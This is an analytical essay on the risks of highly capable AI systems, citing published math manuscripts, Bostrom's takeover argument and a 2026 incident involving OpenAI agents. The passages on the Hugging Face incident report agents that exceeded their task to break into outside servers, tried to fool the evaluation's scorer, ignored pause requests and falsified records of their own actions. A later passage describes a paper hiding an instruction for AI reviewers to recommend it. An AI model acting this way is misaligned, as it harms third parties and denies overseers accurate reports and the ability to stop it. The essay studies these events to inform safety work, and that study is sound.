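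Copies of one model are also easier to coordinate, which Tomašev and colleagues count as an advantage, because members with the same training are less likely to have conflicting aims. This makes the group safer only if the shared aims are good. An operator who uses one model as planner, worker and critic can limit damage by giving each role its own permissions and context, but the critic won't be independent in the way Drexler had in mind.

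## What such a system could do if aligned and if misaligned

The same abilities can serve good aims or bad ones. A system that knows toxicology well could design safer medicines or more effective poisons, and one that finds software flaws could fix them or use them to break in. Many writers therefore expect breadth, speed and numbers to make a superintelligence extremely useful if aligned and extremely dangerous if misaligned.

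Even a highly capable aligned system is useful only if its work is correct and people can tell that it is, and a misaligned one is dangerous only if it can affect the world before anyone stops it. The AI systems of 2026 are not superintelligent, but they have already done expert work on a large scale, and hundreds of agents have taken part in a single attack that nobody ordered.

### Hundreds of mathematical manuscripts

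On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 families, each with a main result and sometimes its consequences or alternative proofs. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems. An average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium chatbot.

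The manuscripts are good evidence of breadth within mathematics. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* mentions a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, from theoretical computer science, and a claimed answer to a 1940s question about operator algebras. Few mathematicians could do research in both areas. But OpenAI chose which results to publish, and it says the model failed on thousands of problems. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wants the company to publish those problems too, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), which would show where the model is weak.

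About 42% of the main results came with a computer-checked proof in Lean. If each family has one main result, about 216 had no such proof. If an expert needs two weeks to check each of these, checking them all would take more than eight years of work, while the model produced them with the equivalent of 27 days of ChatGPT Pro. People can divide the checking, but only a few may know enough about any particular problem.

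A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one invalidated a construction that the other two used. It also revised 14 others, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

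A Lean proof helps only if it proves the claim people care about. In September, OpenAI published a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, with a Lean version. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge later found that the Lean version didn't match the written proof. Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

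A 1,147-page manuscript on Yang–Mills theory, a part of particle physics, caused a sharper dispute. The blog post *The Shepherds Release the Flock* rejects claims that the manuscript solves half of a Millennium Prize problem. It adds that the first expert assessments mainly compared the Lean code with OpenAI's description of the result. Such a comparison can't show whether the result matters to physicists.

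The way the manuscripts are written also makes them harder to check. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of them as AI slop, although Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he read were better at citing other people's work. Michael Douglas, a Harvard mathematician, considers the release the start of a new era. These opinions are compatible, since a collection this large can contain both important discoveries and unreadable papers.

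### A software translation and disputes over credit

The 500,000-line program that AI translated in under two weeks was Bun, which runs JavaScript code. Genewein and colleagues report that the AI translated it from the language Zig into Rust. At ten tokens per line, the new version would have about five million tokens. A single instance generating 79 tokens per second could write them in less than 18 hours, so most of the two weeks probably went to other work, such as testing and correcting the code.

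The case is therefore better evidence of speed on a whole project than tokens per second. However, it is weak evidence of breadth, and a translated program is unusually easy to check. Engineers can run the old and new programs on the same inputs and compare the results, whereas a hospital that wants a new records system has no finished version to compare it with.

Disputes over credit make it harder to judge what a model contributed to a discovery. In September 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic had announced its model Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. According to the New York Times, a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If so, the model built on years of laboratory work that fast thinking could not have replaced. It may still have contributed something useful by connecting those findings with other research.

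Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, mathematicians who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem, made a similar complaint. They alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which the company denied. Critics had also accused OpenAI of misconduct over an earlier batch of ten results, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. To predict what a million instances could discover on their own, researchers need to know how much the models relied on people, and checking that a proof is correct doesn't show this.

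### The argument for danger

In his 2014 book, Bostrom listed six areas in which a superintelligence might have an overwhelming advantage: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic production. A system wouldn't need all six at the start, because one that was very good at improving AI could use that skill to acquire the others. Bostrom also warned that a misaligned system might cooperate while it was weak and turn against people only once it expected to win. At worst, it could gain what he called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take complete control of the world.

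Yudkowsky and Soares also argue, in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, that strong superiority on one or two dimensions may be enough for an AI to win, because groups of people have often used fairly small advantages in technology and planning to dominate others. Their example is the Spanish conquistadors. But the conquistadors also had many thousands of local allies and benefited from smallpox epidemics. A small advantage can therefore be decisive in the right circumstances, and a misaligned AI would need favourable circumstances too, though it might create some by paying or deceiving people.

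Speed would make such a system harder to stop. If a regulator takes 30 days to respond, an instance running at ten times human speed has the equivalent of 300 days to prepare. A million such instances would together have more than 800,000 person-years. They couldn't use all of that time productively, but planning, writing software and sending messages are among the activities that could speed up most.

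Copying adds the danger that one flaw will affect every instance. Suppose 5,000 hospitals use copies of one model to check prescriptions, and the model misreads a new format for writing doses. All the copies would start making this mistake on the day the new format arrived. Human pharmacists might make it too, but at different times, and the others would learn from the first few cases.

This uniformity also helps with repairs. Once developers understand the flaw, they can correct one set of parameters and send it to every hospital. A flaw in the model's aims is harder to deal with, because the copies may work together on the wrong goal before anyone notices.

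### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents worked together on a wrong goal during an OpenAI evaluation called ExploitGym. Each task asked an agent to retrieve hidden data by using a known flaw in a program. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were meant to work alone, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Some tasks were impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) notes that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with each other.

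One agent that couldn't solve its task left a request for help in a software service that all the agents could reach. Others found it and replied. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They gained control of some of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

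The agents were mostly trying to find out how the evaluation would score them. They had already worked out how to produce the hidden data without using the intended flaw, but they expected the automatic scorer to read the record of their actions and reject such an answer. They broke into Hugging Face to look for ways to deceive the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check that record, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

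METR's investigators found considerable organisation among the agents. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that originated with it. Some agents persuaded others with little budget left to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but might help the group. METR concludes that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, however long it ran.

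But the agents interfered with each other's work and ignored requests to pause, much like the small programming teams that overwrote each other's files. By 13 July the agents still hadn't found a general way to fool the scorer. The investigators found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

When agents recognised that the attack was wrong, some refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code, then went ahead after another agent posted its approval with a six-minute deadline. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

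That share doesn't show what a typical agent would do, because these agents had already found the board and stayed there. The 1,200 participants were at most 6% of the agents launched, if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. Many of the others may never have found the board.

METR's investigation also had limits. The team spent six days at OpenAI, had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable, and did not examine events after 13 July. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, although METR says that, except where noted, the removals left out nothing important to its conclusions.

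People responded much more slowly than the agents acted. The agents gained control of a Hugging Face server on 11 July and had spread to several groups of servers by the next day. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's security system raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company linked its agents to the attack a day later.

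OpenAI could have acted sooner. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. The delay therefore came partly from poor communication between people. Faster AI didn't cause that problem, but it would make it more harmful.

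### Whether each member has to be superhuman

The incident supports the patchwork AGI hypothesis's assumption that a group can do things its members can't. It isn't a clean test of whether human-level members would be enough, because the agents were already very good at hacking. They found several previously unknown security flaws, which most human programmers couldn't do.

Having many agents helps most when a task allows many attempts and needs only one success. Suppose each of 700 agents has a 0.5% chance of finding a way into a network. If their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 97%. If the agents are copies that all try the same few ideas, the chance is much lower. A message board can raise it again by showing agents which ideas have failed, and it also lets them share the first one that works.

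More agents also means more working hours. An attack by 700 agents that run continuously involves 16,800 agent-hours a day, compared with 160 hours for a security team of 20 people who work eight-hour shifts. The team has advantages of its own, such as the ability to disconnect its servers.

Other projects benefit less from having more members. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay from the GPT-4 era, suggests that a million copies of Einstein working on one project would spend much of their time on routine work or waiting for experimental results. It also points out that a team of AIs never has to wait for its only expert on a subject, because it can copy that expert. Many human-level instances could therefore be dangerous in fields such as hacking and fraud, where the work divides easily and doesn't require a rare insight. They would have a harder time inventing a technology that human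 experts have tried and failed to develop for decades.

It is also hard to make up for a lack of skill by adding more workers. In an example from the same essay, a less able programmer makes a plan with twice as many steps and spends twice as long on each, so the project takes four times as long. With several levels of planning, the difference grows. A hundred such programmers may produce a worse design than one excellent programmer, because flaws in the overall plan affect everyone's work.

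### An accident or a plot

In some ways, the Hugging Face incident resembles the industrial accidents that Hägele and colleagues expect from advanced AI. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account of the incident, as saying that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI describes the group of agents as less than perfectly coherent. The agents misunderstood the scorer, so they put enormous effort into something that brought them no benefit.

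But hundreds of agents pursued the same unauthorised aim for days, divided up the work and kept going when one approach failed, so their behaviour wasn't random. They also shared a false belief about the scorer, which makes this error bias rather than variance.

The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, which rarely happens in industrial accidents. METR found that at least 96 of about 1,300 agents, or roughly 7%, had made the record show a different action from the one they took. The cases it found were small tests, and the agents' written reasoning was about the automatic scorer rather than human investigators. However, the same methods could also mislead people, and METR can't rule out more extensive falsification that it missed.

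An incoherent system is safer than a coherent one in at least one respect. To take control of the world, a system would probably have to hide its aims and keep to a plan for months or years, and these agents weren't that patient. Their activity was also easy to notice, because it made one of OpenAI's internal services unavailable in early July. But an incoherent system can still do great harm by accident. For example, agents searching for an answer key could endanger patients by shutting down a hospital's computers.

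### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think those who argue that such a system would be dangerous infer power from capability too quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they define power as the ability to change one's environment, and point out that people decide how much power to give a system. They also expect institutions to slow the use of AI. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Genewein and colleagues include this scenario among the possible futures and describe AI's effects in it as profound but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones.

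Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that, in addition to alignment, AI safety should rely on the controls engineers use for other technologies, such as limited permissions, monitoring and systems that fail safely. OpenAI's later tests support this. When the company ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software controls of its public ChatGPT service, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than 100-fold. It also found that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. Ordinary precautions might therefore have prevented the incident. OpenAI already had some of them but hadn't applied them to this evaluation.

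The argument's main weakness is that institutions slow useful work more than harmful work. A new drug can't reach patients until regulators approve it, doctors learn about it and factories produce it. The agents were able to attack Hugging Face's servers without its approval. Many important systems already connect to the internet, so a misaligned AI could harm them even if their owners haven't adopted AI.

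AI companies may also remove the checks that slow these systems down. They use their own models earlier and more widely than most organisations do, and a company that reviews every action by hand will fall behind one that doesn't. After the incident, OpenAI required staff to pause the relevant activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. That is quick for people, but 700 agents that each write 80 tokens per second could write about 100 million tokens in that time.

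Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger case against a sudden takeover of the world. A system that controlled some servers wouldn't automatically control power stations, armies or chip factories, and it would still need people or robots to run them. The Hugging Face incident is good evidence that agents can gain unauthorised access and coordinate, but weak evidence about the later steps of a takeover. Those steps would become easier if governments and companies handed more of the relevant work to AI.

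Slow adoption also gives people time to learn from failures. *Intermediate Superintelligence* predicted a messy transition over years or decades, with some incidents serious enough to provoke a response but still recoverable. OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot", paused some of its training and extended its monitoring. People can learn this way only while failures remain visible, and the agents' attempts to falsify their records are a reason to doubt that they always will.

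### Misalignment and misuse

A system can also cause harm by doing exactly what someone asks. Distinguishing this from misalignment requires comparing what the user wants with what the system does.

| | The system does what its user wants | The system pursues something else |
|---|---|---|
| The user wants something harmless | Useful work | Misaligned action |
| The user wants something harmful | Misuse | Refusal, or a different harm |

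The Hugging Face incident was misaligned action because OpenAI's staff had asked the agents to hack only the programs in the test. If a criminal had told the same agents to attack Hugging Face, the attack would have been misuse, though the damage could have been identical.

Developers usually want their systems to refuse such requests, so a system that helps a criminal follows the user's aims but acts against the developer's. This conflict doesn't arise if the developer itself has harmful aims. A government or company could use an obedient collection of specialists to spy on opponents or seize power, and making the system more obedient would only make this easier.

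Some attacks come from people who are neither the developer nor the user. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a scientific paper that contained a hidden instruction telling any AI reviewer to recommend it. The instruction was in tiny type, in the same colour as the graph around it. A reviewer who uploaded the paper to a language model might have received a favourable assessment without knowing why. The publisher has since retracted the paper. In a collection made of copies, thousands of people could get the same bad advice because of such a trick.

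These problems need partly different remedies. Checking customers' identities can reduce misuse, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because no customer was involved. Training agents to stop when a task is impossible addresses one cause of that incident, but it doesn't help against someone who wants to attack a company and has a model that will carry out the attack. Monitoring agents and limiting their permissions help with both problems, unless the person who controls these safeguards is the one with harmful aims.

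Misuse may also spread faster than the most capable models do. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a given AI job falls by a factor of four each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Far more people could then afford it, including some whom no AI company would accept as customers. OpenAI expects that other models, including ones anyone can download, will soon have abilities comparable to those of its agents.

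Defenders will have the same cheap labour. The AI system that found nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel also checked them and drafted repairs. But an attacker who finds one of the same flaws can use it that day, while a repair doesn't protect a computer until its owner installs it, and some owners take months.
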